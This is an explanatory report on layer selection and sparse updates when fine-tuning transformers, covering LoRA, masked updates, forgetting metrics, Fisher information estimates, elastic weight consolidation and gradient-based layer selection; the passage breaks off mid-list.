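# Which Layers of a Transformer Should Be Updated: Layer Selection, Sparse Updates and Fisher Information

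## What does it mean to choose where a transformer is updated?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. To teach a trained model something new, such as an unfamiliar programming language or a fact that has changed, developers usually fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on new examples. They can update every weight, or they can freeze most of them and choose which ones to train. The choice matters because a model's abilities share the same weights, so changing them for one purpose can damage other abilities.

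### Inside one layer

A transformer language model turns each token of the input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the output of the last layer into a probability for every possible next token. A layer is one complete block, with its attention, feed-forward network and normalisation. *Where to Adapt Matters* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Many authors also call a single weight matrix a "linear layer". To avoid confusion, this report calls a single matrix or component inside a layer a module.

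Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the layer by way of the residual stream. Each token has one vector of fixed length that runs from the bottom of the model to the top, and each component takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it. In the common design a layer does this twice:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad y = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x'))$$

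Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies its entries by learned gains. Attention is the only component that moves information between tokens. Three matrices, the query, key and value projections, turn each token's vector into three shorter vectors. The dot product of one token's query with a second token's key, after scaling and normalising, determines how much of the second token's value vector is added to the first token's result. Several of these computations, called heads, run in parallel, and a fourth matrix, the output projection, maps their joined results back to the width of the stream.

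The feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each token separately. The textbook version has two matrices. Many recent models use a gated version called SwiGLU, with three:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\mathrm{silu}(xW_{gate}) \odot xW_{up}\big)\,W_{down}$$

The gate- and up-projections each widen the vector. The model applies silu, a smooth nonlinearity, to the gate-projection's output and multiplies the result entry by entry with the up-projection's output. The down-projection then returns the product to the original width. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists this design for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models that researchers often use for experiments.

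Since every component adds to the same stream, changing a weight in layer 3 alters the input of every layer above it. Some newer models also mix different kinds of layers. According to *ArchSpace* (2026), Qwen3.5 repeats a group of four layers, three that use Gated DeltaNet, a substitute for ordinary attention, and one that uses full attention. Choosing which layers to update in such a model also means choosing which mechanism to update.

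### One gradient step, with and without restrictions

Training compares the model's predictions with the correct next tokens and condenses the errors into one number, the loss $L$. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. A gradient step moves every weight a small distance the other way, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

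Full fine-tuning applies this to all weights. To restrict it, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, fix a set $S$ of trainable coordinates, a coordinate being a single weight, and insert an operator $P_S$ that sets the gradient to zero everywhere else:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,P_S\nabla L(\theta)$$

The fixed list $S$ is a mask. Training only certain layers or modules is the special case in which $S$ consists of whole blocks of coordinates. Iordache and colleagues ran their experiments on image classifiers, but the equation isn't specific to them. They also prove that, for a smooth loss and a small enough step, the loss falls by at least a constant times $\|P_S\nabla L\|^2$. So a mask over coordinates with large gradients guarantees quick early progress on the new data, but the bound doesn't cover the effect on old abilities.

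A mask has to act on the whole update, because zeroing a weight's gradient does not by itself keep the weight fixed. AdamW, the usual optimiser, also shrinks each weight slightly at every step (weight decay). The set of trainable weights can also change during training. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replace some MLPs with a table of memory slots and, for each batch of examples, update only some of the slots that the batch activates.

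LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the form of the change instead. It freezes a matrix $W$ of shape $N \times d$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ of shape $N \times r$ and $B$ of shape $r \times d$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $N$ or $d$. The model computes $xW + xAB$ in place of $xW$. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the method rests on the hypothesis that fine-tuning updates have low intrinsic rank. LoRA trains few numbers, but it is not a sparse update, because $W + AB$ usually differs from $W$ in every entry.

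Researchers disagree about how closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning, and part of the disagreement is about where to put the adapters, the matrices LoRA adds. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects the results. On GPT-3, adapters of rank 1 to 8 on the attention projections matched or beat full fine-tuning with 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters. On LLaMA 7B, adapters on only the query and value projections did worse than full fine-tuning, while adapters on every linear module matched it. On Llama-2-7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning, and rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) cites a similar conflict between a finding that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and a report from Thinking Machines Lab that it performs as well when enough layers have adapters.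 A LoRA result is hard to interpret without knowing the rank and which modules had adapters.

### Three ways to train 1% of a model

Updates to a transformer can be restricted at three scales: whole layers, modules, and single coordinates. A parameter count of Qwen3-1.7B shows how much these differ in size. Its configuration file on Hugging Face lists 28 layers, a residual stream of width 2,048 and an MLP width of 6,144. Each of the three MLP matrices in a layer has 2,048 × 6,144 ≈ 12.6 million weights. The query and output projections have 4.2 million each and the key and value projections 2.1 million each, so the four attention matrices together are as large as one MLP matrix. A layer has about 50.3 million weights (normalisation adds only about four thousand), and the 28 layers have 1.41 billion. The table of token vectors adds 311 million, for a total of 1.72 billion.

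One per cent of that is 17.2 million weights, about a third of one layer. At least three very different updates fit the description:

| Choice | Trainable numbers | Share of model size | Original weights that can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MLP matrix and one query projection, in one layer | 16.8 million | 0.98% | 16.8 million, all in that layer |
| A mask over 1% of the entries of every matrix | 17.2 million | 1.00% | 17.2 million, across all 28 layers |
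| LoRA of rank 16 on all seven projections of every layer | 17.4 million | 1.01% | 1.41 billion |

The scattered mask, which makes 1% of the weights trainable, can change practically every output of every module. Each output of a down-projection, for example, depends on 6,144 weights, and the mask makes about 61 of them trainable. By contrast, the update in the first row leaves 27 layers unchanged.

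Evidence about whole layers doesn't carry over to individual weights, or vice versa. Suppose a small fraction of the weights matters greatly for a task, and these weights are spread evenly across the layers. All layers would then have about the same average importance, so choosing layers by that average would achieve nothing, although choosing individual weights might achieve a lot. Layers can also differ greatly in importance while the weights within each layer differ little.

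### Measuring what a model gains and loses

Plasticity is the capacity to learn something new. Losing it is different from forgetting, because a model can lose plasticity whether or not it keeps its old knowledge. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, distinguish two ways to measure it. One is to record how well the model learns each new task as it arrives, which allows a fair comparison over time only if the tasks are equally hard. The other is to pause training at intervals and test a copy of the model on a held-out task. They used the second method on small transformers of 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting the token table), which they trained on eight languages in rotation. After each rotation they trained a copy on Vietnamese, recorded how fast its loss fell, and discarded the copy. The models with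 5 and 12 million parameters learned more slowly right after the first rotation, while the model with 83 million slowed only after the seventh.

Interference is the damage that learning one thing does to what the model could already do. For a single small step its size follows from the two gradients:

$$\Delta L_{old} \approx -\eta \sum_{j \in S} \frac{\partial L_{old}}{\partial \theta_j}\,\frac{\partial L_{new}}{\partial \theta_j}$$

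Updating a coordinate on which the two gradients have opposite signs raises the old loss. If the model has already settled on the old data, the old gradient is near zero and the damage depends mainly on how sharply the old loss curves. Fisher information, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a weight, is used to estimate this curvature. Interference is hard to avoid in ordinary MLPs because, as Goyal and colleagues point out, every weight takes part in processing every token, so any change can in principle affect all future inputs.

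Forgetting is the loss that results. Iordache and colleagues compute it over $T$ tasks learned in sequence, with $A_t^{(i)}$ the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$:

$$\bar{F} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{t \le T} A_t^{(i)} - A_T^{(i)}\Big)$$

A task that peaked at 80% and ended at 65% contributes 15 points. This score cannot fall below zero because the formula's maximum includes the final accuracy, so an old task that improves with later training counts as zero. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) instead uses the signed average change on earlier tasks, which includes such improvements.

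Retention is how well a model still performs on earlier or general abilities after an update, and it is always measured on particular tests. Pang and colleagues trained models on mathematics or code and then tested them on three commonsense benchmarks, which they describe as a focused check rather than a comprehensive one. A drop in score may also overstate the loss. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) argues that a model that does badly on an old task right after new training may recover quickly given a few examples, and that the usual metrics miss this.

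How well a method learns new tasks and how much it forgets are hard to interpret separately. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on BERT, an older transformer, over a sequence of text-classification tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA. Since LoRA forgot less and still finished with lower accuracy, it must have learned the tasks less well to begin with, which left it less to forget. Compared with a sparser method, LoRA can instead learn more and forget more. In *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), a LoRA adapter on a compressed model reached 99.46% on a text version of a digit-recognition task and a sparse adapter reached 98.37%, but the LoRA model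 forgot significantly more.

### A sequence of tasks, or one correction

These measures were developed around continual learning, in which a model is trained on a series of tasks and must remain able to perform all of them. Where the model is updated for one task therefore affects later tasks. Training the same few weights every time makes the tasks interfere with one another, while using new weights for each task leaves fewer for the next. The model's long-term ability to learn new tasks, called plasticity, matters here as much as its retention of old ones.

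A targeted update, such as correcting the name of a country's prime minister, is a much smaller change. It needs hardly any long-run plasticity, but it must be precise. The model should give the new answer however the question is worded, and its answers about other countries should stay the same. A general benchmark could easily miss an imprecise update, since one wrong answer about a related fact barely changes an average. Much practical work falls between the two settings. For example, Goyal and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 trivia questions while tracking its loss on school mathematics and its accuracy on a separate set of factual questions.

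### Why restrict an update at all

The oldest reason to choose where a transformer is updated is to save memory and compute. AdamW stores two extra numbers for each trainable weight, which takes about 14 gigabytes for all of Qwen3-1.7B at 32-bit precision and about 0.14 gigabytes for 1% of it. The location of the trainable weights also matters, because training computes gradients backwards from the output and can stop at the lowest trainable layer. Training only the top few layers therefore skips most of the backward pass, while a mask scattered over all layers requires the entire pass, however few weights it selects. Pang and colleagues placed LoRA adapters only in selected layers, which used 4.2 to 14.4% less peak memory and took 10.0 to 29.6% less training time than LoRA in all layers.

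To preserve a model's old abilities, it helps to update weights that those abilities depend on little. These weights are not necessarily near the top, where training takes the least compute. Pang and colleagues trained single layers alone and found that the layers differ both in what the model gains and in what it loses.

Developers may also want to know which weights an update changed, so that they can inspect or undo it. A change to one module is the simplest to describe. A 1% mask identifies the changed weights exactly, but the list has 17 million entries. A LoRA adapter changes every entry of the matrices it covers, but it is the easiest to undo because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, developers can keep it as a separate file and remove it. Knowing where the weights changed does not establish how the model's behaviour changed, since the effects of changing even one matrix pass through the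 residual stream into every layer above.

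## What does Fisher information measure, and how is it estimated in a large model?

Fisher information measures how much a small change in a weight would alter the probabilities of a model's outputs. Weights with low Fisher information can often change a lot with little effect on the output. Ronald Fisher introduced the measure in statistics in 1922 to describe how much an observation reveals about an unknown parameter. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights and the observation is an output of the model.

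### From a change in weights to a change in outputs

Write $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient of the log-probability, $s = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the score. The Fisher matrix is the average of the score's outer product with itself, over prompts and over responses drawn from the model:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[s\,s^\top\big]$$

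The standard way to compare the model's outputs before and after a change $\delta$ in the weights is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of $\log p_\theta - \log p_{\theta+\delta}$ over responses from the original model, and it is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Expanding the new log-probability to second order, with $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p_\theta$, gives

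$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\delta}) \approx -\delta^\top \mathbb{E}[s] - \tfrac12\,\delta^\top \mathbb{E}[H]\,\delta$$

The linear term vanishes. Probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so $\mathbb{E}[s] = \sum_y \nabla p_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$. The same fact settles the second term. Differentiating $\log p_\theta$ twice gives $H = \nabla^2 p_\theta / p_\theta - s s^\top$, and the first part again averages to zero, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[H] = -F$. Therefore

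$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\delta}) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

Pang and colleagues prove this under smoothness conditions, with an error that shrinks faster than the squared length of $\delta$. For a language model, the hardest condition to meet is that $\delta$ be small, and a long fine-tuning run may violate it. The formula also measures change rather than harm, so an update that corrects a wrong answer raises the KL divergence just as one that spoils a right answer does.

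### A softmax with two weights

Take a model that chooses between two tokens, A and B, and let its two weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. With $\theta_1 = \ln 9 \approx 2.197$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, token A has probability 0.9. The score is $(0.1, -0.1)$ if the model produces A and $(-0.9, 0.9)$ if it produces B. Weighting the two outer products by 0.9 and 0.1 gives

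$$F = 0.9\begin{pmatrix}0.01 & -0.01\\ -0.01 & 0.01\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}0.81 & -0.81\\ -0.81 & 0.81\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.09 & -0.09\\ -0.09 & 0.09\end{pmatrix}$$

If $\theta_1$ rises by 0.1, the formula gives a KL divergence of $\tfrac12 \times 0.09 \times 0.01 = 0.00045$, and the exact value is 0.00044. If $\theta_1$ rises by 1, the formula gives 0.045 and the exact value is 0.035, so the formula's value is about 30% too high.

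The 0.09 on the diagonal is also a variance. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, show that at a single token position a weight's Fisher information is the variance, across possible next tokens, of the weight's effect on their logits. Here $\theta_1$ moves A's logit by 1 and B's by 0, so the variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. A weight that raised both logits equally would have zero Fisher information, however large the increase. In their example, the prefix is "She drank a cup of", and a weight that raises the logits of liquids in general may raise "tea" and "coffee" alike, in which case it hardly affects the choice between them.

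A weight can also have low Fisher information simply because the model assigns nearly all the probability to one answer. If A had probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, the diagonal entries would fall from 0.09 to 0.0099.

### Keeping only the diagonal

For Qwen3-1.7B, with its 1.72 billion weights, the full matrix would have about $3 \times 10^{18}$ entries. Most work on large models keeps only the diagonal, one number $F_i$ per weight, which takes about 6.9 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The predicted change in output becomes $\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\,\delta_i^2$, as if each weight acted alone. In the two-token model this goes wrong as soon as both weights move:

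| Change in $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ | Full matrix | Diagonal only | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.1, 0) | 0.00045 | 0.00045 | 0.00044 |
| (+0.1, +0.1) | 0 | 0.0009 | 0 |
| (+0.1, −0.1) | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 |

The error can be much larger in a big model. Suppose a thousand weights have the same Fisher information and push the output in the same direction. Moving them together changes the output a thousand times as much as the diagonal predicts. Low diagonal values therefore don't guarantee that a large group of weights is safe to change.

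Some approximations keep part of the information about interactions between weights that the diagonal drops. Kronecker-factored approximations, which some model-editing methods use, keep a compressed form of the interactions within a matrix. For image-generating diffusion models, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes an approximation built from a single direction in weight space and reports that it preserves performance on old tasks better than the diagonal does.

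### Elastic weight consolidation

The diagonal entered continual learning through elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced at DeepMind. After training on task A has ended at weights $\theta^*_A$, they compute $F_i$ on task A's data and then train on task B with an added penalty:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

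EWC acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value. The spring's stiffness is proportional to the weight's Fisher information on the old task, and $\lambda$ scales the stiffness of all the springs together. If task B pulls on a weight with a roughly constant gradient $g_i$, the weight settles $g_i/(\lambda F_i)$ away from its old value. Under the same gradient, a weight with a hundred times the Fisher information moves a hundredth as far. EWC is therefore similar to a soft mask, since it makes some weights much harder to move without freezing any.

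The formal justification is Bayesian. The posterior over the parameters after task A becomes the prior for task B, and is approximated by a Gaussian centered on $\theta^*_A$ with the Fisher diagonal as its precision (inverse variance). This relies on training on task A having ended near a minimum, where the Fisher matrix approximates the curvature of the loss.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a different fixed shuffling of the pixels for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier shufflings. An equal penalty on changing each weight preserved task A much better but left too little freedom to learn task B, while EWC allowed the network to retain task A and learn task B. This comparison is informative because the two methods differ only in how they distribute the penalty across weights. They also trained an agent on ten Atari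 games in turn, counting human-level play or better as one point per game. Without EWC the total stayed below one point, whereas with it the agent learned several games. The agent also had a separate replay memory and a few weights of its own for each game, so EWC was not its only protection against forgetting. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the MNIST experiment in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and again found much less forgetting than with plain training, but slightly slower learning of new tasks.

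EWC depends on the scale of the Fisher values as well as their ranking. In language-model experiments, *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) rescales each task's Fisher values to have the same average as the first task's before adding them up, so that a task with large raw values doesn't dominate the penalty. Rescaling every task to an average of one instead would have changed the effective strength of $\lambda$ by several orders of magnitude.

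### Model Fisher and empirical Fisher

The definition above averages over answers drawn from the model. This is the model Fisher. Much published work computes the empirical Fisher instead, which uses the answers in a dataset:

$$\hat F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

*FisherEdit* (2026), a method for changing facts in language models, is typical of current practice. It computes this quantity once, on 1,000 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and processes them one at a time so that each gradient is squared separately. The terminology can be confusing because statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for a matrix computed from real inputs and answers sampled from the model, which machine-learning researchers call the Fisher.

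Despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sample-based estimate of the model Fisher, because the answers in the dataset do not come from the model's distribution, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019). The two quantities converge at a minimum only if the model can represent the true distribution of answers and there is enough data for the model's size. Large networks tend not to meet the second condition. They can fit their training data almost perfectly, which drives every individual gradient, and therefore the empirical Fisher, towards zero. High accuracy does not show that the first condition holds. In Kunstner and colleagues' logistic-regression examples, models that violated it reached at least 85% accuracy, while one that met it reached 73%. James Martens had already objected in *New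 insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) that the empirical Fisher is considerably less useful than the model Fisher as a measure of curvature.

In the two-token model, if the dataset's answer is always A and the model is 90% confident in A, each diagonal entry of the empirical Fisher is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, a ninth of the model Fisher's entry. At 99% confidence, it is one ninety-ninth. If the dataset's answer is B and the model is 90% confident in A, the entry is 0.81, so one mislabelled example contributes as much to the empirical Fisher as 81 correct ones.

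*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) reports the same imbalance in a small trained classifier. With 5% of the labels flipped, the flipped examples contributed 78% of the total empirical Fisher. Dividing each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the output reduced their share to 5%.

How much these objections matter depends on the use. Kunstner and colleagues were writing about natural gradient descent, which multiplies each training step by the inverse of the Fisher matrix and so needs accurate curvature. Wiest justifies using the empirical Fisher in EWC without relying on curvature. An update $\delta$ changes the loss on old example $n$ by about $g_n^\top\delta$, where $g_n$ is that example's gradient. Averaging the square of this change over the old examples gives a quadratic penalty on $\delta$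 whose matrix is exactly the empirical Fisher. However, examples the model has learned well have tiny gradients, so the penalty hardly protects them, even though later training can still make the model forget them. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace EWC's often disappointing results to this effect. They correct it by reversing the sign of the logits when computing the Fisher values, so that confident correct answers produce large gradients. Wiest's division by gradient size raised accuracy by 2.0 points on the image benchmark ImageNet-R (95% interval 0.9 to 3.1), but performed about the same as ordinary EWC on the language benchmark TRACE.

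How much does the choice of estimate matter in practice? van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing the diagonal for EWC. The harder test split the ten classes of the image dataset CIFAR-10 into five tasks, with 30 runs per method and the best $\lambda$ for each:

| Estimate | Answers that enter the gradients | Final accuracy | Training time |
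|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all images | Every class, weighted by the model's probability | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 images | Every class, weighted by the model's probability | 84.6% | 668 s |
| Sampled | One class drawn from the model | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Empirical | The correct class | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Empirical, batched | The correct class, squared after summing over 128 images | 83.4% | 667 s |
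| No EWC | None | 69.5% | 627 s |

van de Ven concludes that exact computation is preferable, on fewer images if necessary. The gap between the exact and the empirical version is 1.6 points, however, and the standard errors are about 0.7 each, so the evidence for a difference is modest. Any version of EWC beat none by about 14 points. On a similar split of MNIST the methods hardly differed at their best settings, but the best $\lambda$ differed by orders of magnitude. Copying $\lambda$ from a paper that used another estimate could therefore make EWC look much worse than it is.

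Computing the model Fisher exactly is infeasible for language models. Qwen3-1.7B has about 152,000 possible next tokens, and each would need its own gradient at every position. In practice, the model Fisher is estimated by sampling. Kunstner and colleagues note that one sampled answer per input gives an unbiased estimate for the same computation as the empirical Fisher. For text, sampling methods can differ in the contexts where they measure sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues let the model write whole responses, which takes extra computation, whereas Wiest keeps the dataset's text and samples only one token from the model at each answer position.

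Response length also affects the estimate. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model Fisher of a response is the expected sum of its per-token terms, because the products between different tokens' scores average to zero. This cancellation fails for answers from a dataset, so squaring each token's score and adding the results gives a different empirical Fisher value from squaring the whole response's score. Averaging the loss over $T$ tokens before squaring its gradient also divides a response's contribution by $T^2$, which shifts weight towards short answers.

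### Reading the diagonal off the optimiser

One of the two extra numbers that AdamW stores for each trainable weight is a running average of squared gradients. With $\bar g_i$ for the mean gradient over the current batch of examples and $\beta_2$ usually 0.999, the update is

$$v_i \leftarrow \beta_2\,v_i + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar g_i^{\,2}$$

Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) ask in *Fishers for Free* whether this accumulator can replace the empirical Fisher diagonal. Unlike the diagonal, the accumulator averages over roughly the last thousand steps, so it includes gradients computed at earlier weights. It also squares the gradients after averaging them over the batch instead of before.

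If a weight's gradient has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across examples, its empirical Fisher is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. Averaging the gradients of $B$ independent examples before squaring gives an expected value of $\mu^2 + \sigma^2/B$ instead. Near the end of training, $\mu$ is close to zero, so the two differ only by the constant factor $B$ and rank the weights the same way. Earlier in training, $\mu$ is larger and the rankings can differ. This fits van de Ven's result that batching barely changed EWC's accuracy but required a very different $\lambda$.

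Li and colleagues substituted the accumulator for the Fisher diagonal in six settings: two ways of merging fine-tuned models, pruning, choosing which weights to fine-tune, predicting which tasks transfer well to others, and EWC. The accumulator did slightly worse in pruning, clearly better in one kind of merging, and about the same elsewhere. They attributed the merging result to the instability of merging. With EWC on ten tasks from the image dataset CIFAR-100, accuracy was 76.0% using the Fisher diagonal and 75.3% using the accumulator. The accumulator's accuracy fell to 61.5% without a correction for scale, and was 72.8% with a shorter average ($\beta_2 = 0.95$). Computing the Fisher diagonal took from 2.5 seconds for pruning to over 14 hours for the task predictions, while loading the accumulator took under a second.

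This is good evidence that the accumulator can stand in for the empirical Fisher when a model has finished training on the relevant data. It is weaker evidence for other uses, because Li and colleagues did not test the accumulator against the model Fisher, their largest language models had under a billion weights, and their weight-selection test kept half of all weights, a much coarser choice than picking the top 1%. Developers also rarely publish optimiser states with their models. Before a model is trained on a new task, there is no accumulator for that task, so the Fisher values still have to be computed from fresh gradients.

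### From single weights to a layer score

To compare layers, one has to condense millions of diagonal entries into one number. Pang and colleagues take the mean over the $d_l$ weights of layer $l$:

$$I_l = \frac{1}{d_l}\sum_{j \in l}\hat F_j$$

They compute this empirical score on the task to be learned, so it is a new-task Fisher score, whereas EWC's penalty uses Fisher scores from the old task. In two small Llama models, on both mathematics and code, the score was generally highest in the early layers, fell with depth, and rose again in the last few layers.

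The alternative to the mean is the sum, also called the trace. All layers in an ordinary transformer have the same number of weights, so the mean and the sum rank them identically. Modules can differ in size, so the two measures can rank them differently. In Qwen3-1.7B, for example, an MLP matrix has six times as many weights as a key projection. If the mean Fisher information per weight is three times as high in the key projection, the key projection ranks first by the mean, but the MLP matrix ranks first by the sum, with twice the total. The appropriate measure depends on how the weights are changed. The expected KL divergence is proportional to the sum if every weight receives an independent small random change of the same typical size, and to the mean if the whole module receives a random change of fixed total length.

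Rescaling is a more awkward problem because it can move a layer up a ranking by Fisher information without changing the function the model computes. In the SwiGLU design, the up-projection's output enters the MLP linearly, so multiplying $W_{up}$ by 10 and dividing $W_{down}$ by 10 leaves every output of the model unchanged. But the gradients of $W_{up}$ become ten times smaller and those of $W_{down}$ ten times larger, so their diagonal Fisher values change by factors of 1/100 and 100.

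The full matrix doesn't have this problem. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) explains that $\delta^\top F \delta$ keeps its value under any smooth change of parameters, provided $\delta$ changes accordingly. The pruning score that Li and colleagues tested, $\tfrac12\theta_i^2F_i$, also stays the same under this particular rescaling, because the factors of 100 cancel. The raw diagonal is still useful, because it correctly describes how much a step of a given size in one weight would alter the output. Ordinary gradient training depends on the scale of the weights too. But a higher diagonal score doesn't show that one layer stores more knowledge than another.

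### Fisher information over the course of training

Older work uses the layer totals to study when a network can still reorganise itself. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained image classifiers on blurred pictures for a number of epochs (passes through the data) and then on sharp pictures for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the damage was permanent, with up to three times the normal error. Temporarily turning the pictures upside down or permuting the labels did no lasting harm. Blurring the pictures for 40 epochs at different points in training did the most harm when the blur began at around epoch 30.

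In normal training, the trace of the model Fisher rose steeply and then fell while accuracy kept improving slowly. The network's vulnerability to a period of blurred images followed nearly the same curve. Achille and colleagues also tracked each layer's share of the total (here a layer is a single convolution, not a transformer block). The middle layers held most of it when the images were sharp, but blurred images moved it to the top layers, and it could partly move back only if the blur ended early. They call this ability to redistribute Fisher information "information plasticity" and argue that a network loses it once the early rise is over. The pattern depended on using the model Fisher, since the size of the gradients for the true labels showed no clear trend.

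The evidence for the account is a correlation between two curves, and the fall in Fisher information may have a simpler cause, since classifiers usually grow more confident as they train. In the two-token model, raising confidence from 90% to 99% lowers Fisher information from 0.09 to 0.0099 without any reorganisation. The total, or trace, is also a poor measure of plasticity on its own. Networks that had trained on blurred pictures kept a substantially higher trace after the blur ended but could not recover, while normally trained networks became hard to disrupt as their trace fell.

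## How can the layers to train be chosen without Fisher information?

Most methods for choosing layers don't use Fisher information. Some train each part of a model separately and keep the part that does best. Others rank layers by gradient size, or first try to work out what each layer does. Nearly all of them choose whole layers, so their results don't show which individual weights to train.

### Surgical fine-tuning

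Image classifiers provide some of the clearest early evidence that the best layers to train depend on the task. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a large dataset, then fine-tuned one part of each network on a small dataset that differed from the first in a known way. Most of the networks were convolutional, with three or four blocks of many layers each and a final classification layer.

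Training only the first block worked best when the new images were blurred or otherwise corrupted. Training a middle block worked best when the classes had new kinds of members, such as unfamiliar vegetables, and training the final layer worked best when the relation between images and labels changed. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, training the best block gave 82.8% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for training everything. On a version of CIFAR-10 with systematically swapped labels, the accuracies were 93.8% and 85.9%.

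Lee and colleagues explain this by which layers stop working on the new data. Suppose every new input is an old input multiplied by an invertible matrix $A$. The first weight matrix can absorb $A^{-1}$, so the rest of the network works as before. Training only the last layer may not be enough, because the frozen first layer may discard information that the last layer needs. Training every layer can also fit the data, but with few examples it may change parts that were already right. To test this directly, they added noise to the weights of the first block. Retraining only that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining the whole network and 33.7% for retraining the last layer. The advantage of training one block shrank as they added data.

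They also tested a vision transformer. On medical images from new hospitals, training only the embedding layer, which turns patches of the image into vectors, gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for training all weights. On satellite photographs, training the last three layers worked best, with 44.9% accuracy compared with 38.9% for training all weights.

Finding the best block this way takes one training run per block, plus held-out examples from the new data. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that needs a single run. Their best one uses the relative gradient norm of each weight matrix or bias vector, with gradient $g$ and current values $\theta$:

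$$\mathrm{RGN} = \frac{\|g\|_2}{\|\theta\|_2}$$

At every epoch they rescale these values to between 0 and 1 and multiply each one by the base learning rate, so parts with relatively large gradients learn faster and the others slow down without necessarily freezing. The rule matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but did worse than tuning only the best block on six of them. The largest gap was on the swapped labels, where the rule reached 87.7%.

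The relative gradient norm still depends on the scale of the weights, even though it divides by their size. Multiplying a SwiGLU up-projection by 10 and dividing the down-projection by 10, which distorts diagonal Fisher values, also divides the up-projection's relative gradient norm by 100 and multiplies the down-projection's by 100.

### Following the gradient during training

Later methods for language models reselect the layers during training. *AdaGradSelect*, by Kumar, Gupta and Chawla (2025), starts by scoring each layer by the sum of the gradient norms of its weight matrices. This score resembles the empirical Fisher, but it is computed after averaging the gradients over a batch, so gradients with opposite signs from different examples cancel out.

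In a first experiment, Kumar and colleagues updated only the highest-scoring layers at each step, counting the token table and the final normalisation as separate units. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, updating 2 of 25 units per step came close to full fine-tuning and took about 15% less time. The early layers received most of the updates.

AdaGradSelect avoids ranking the gradients at every step. In the first epoch it makes one of two choices at each step:

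1. With probability $\epsilon$, it selects the layers with the largest gradient norms.
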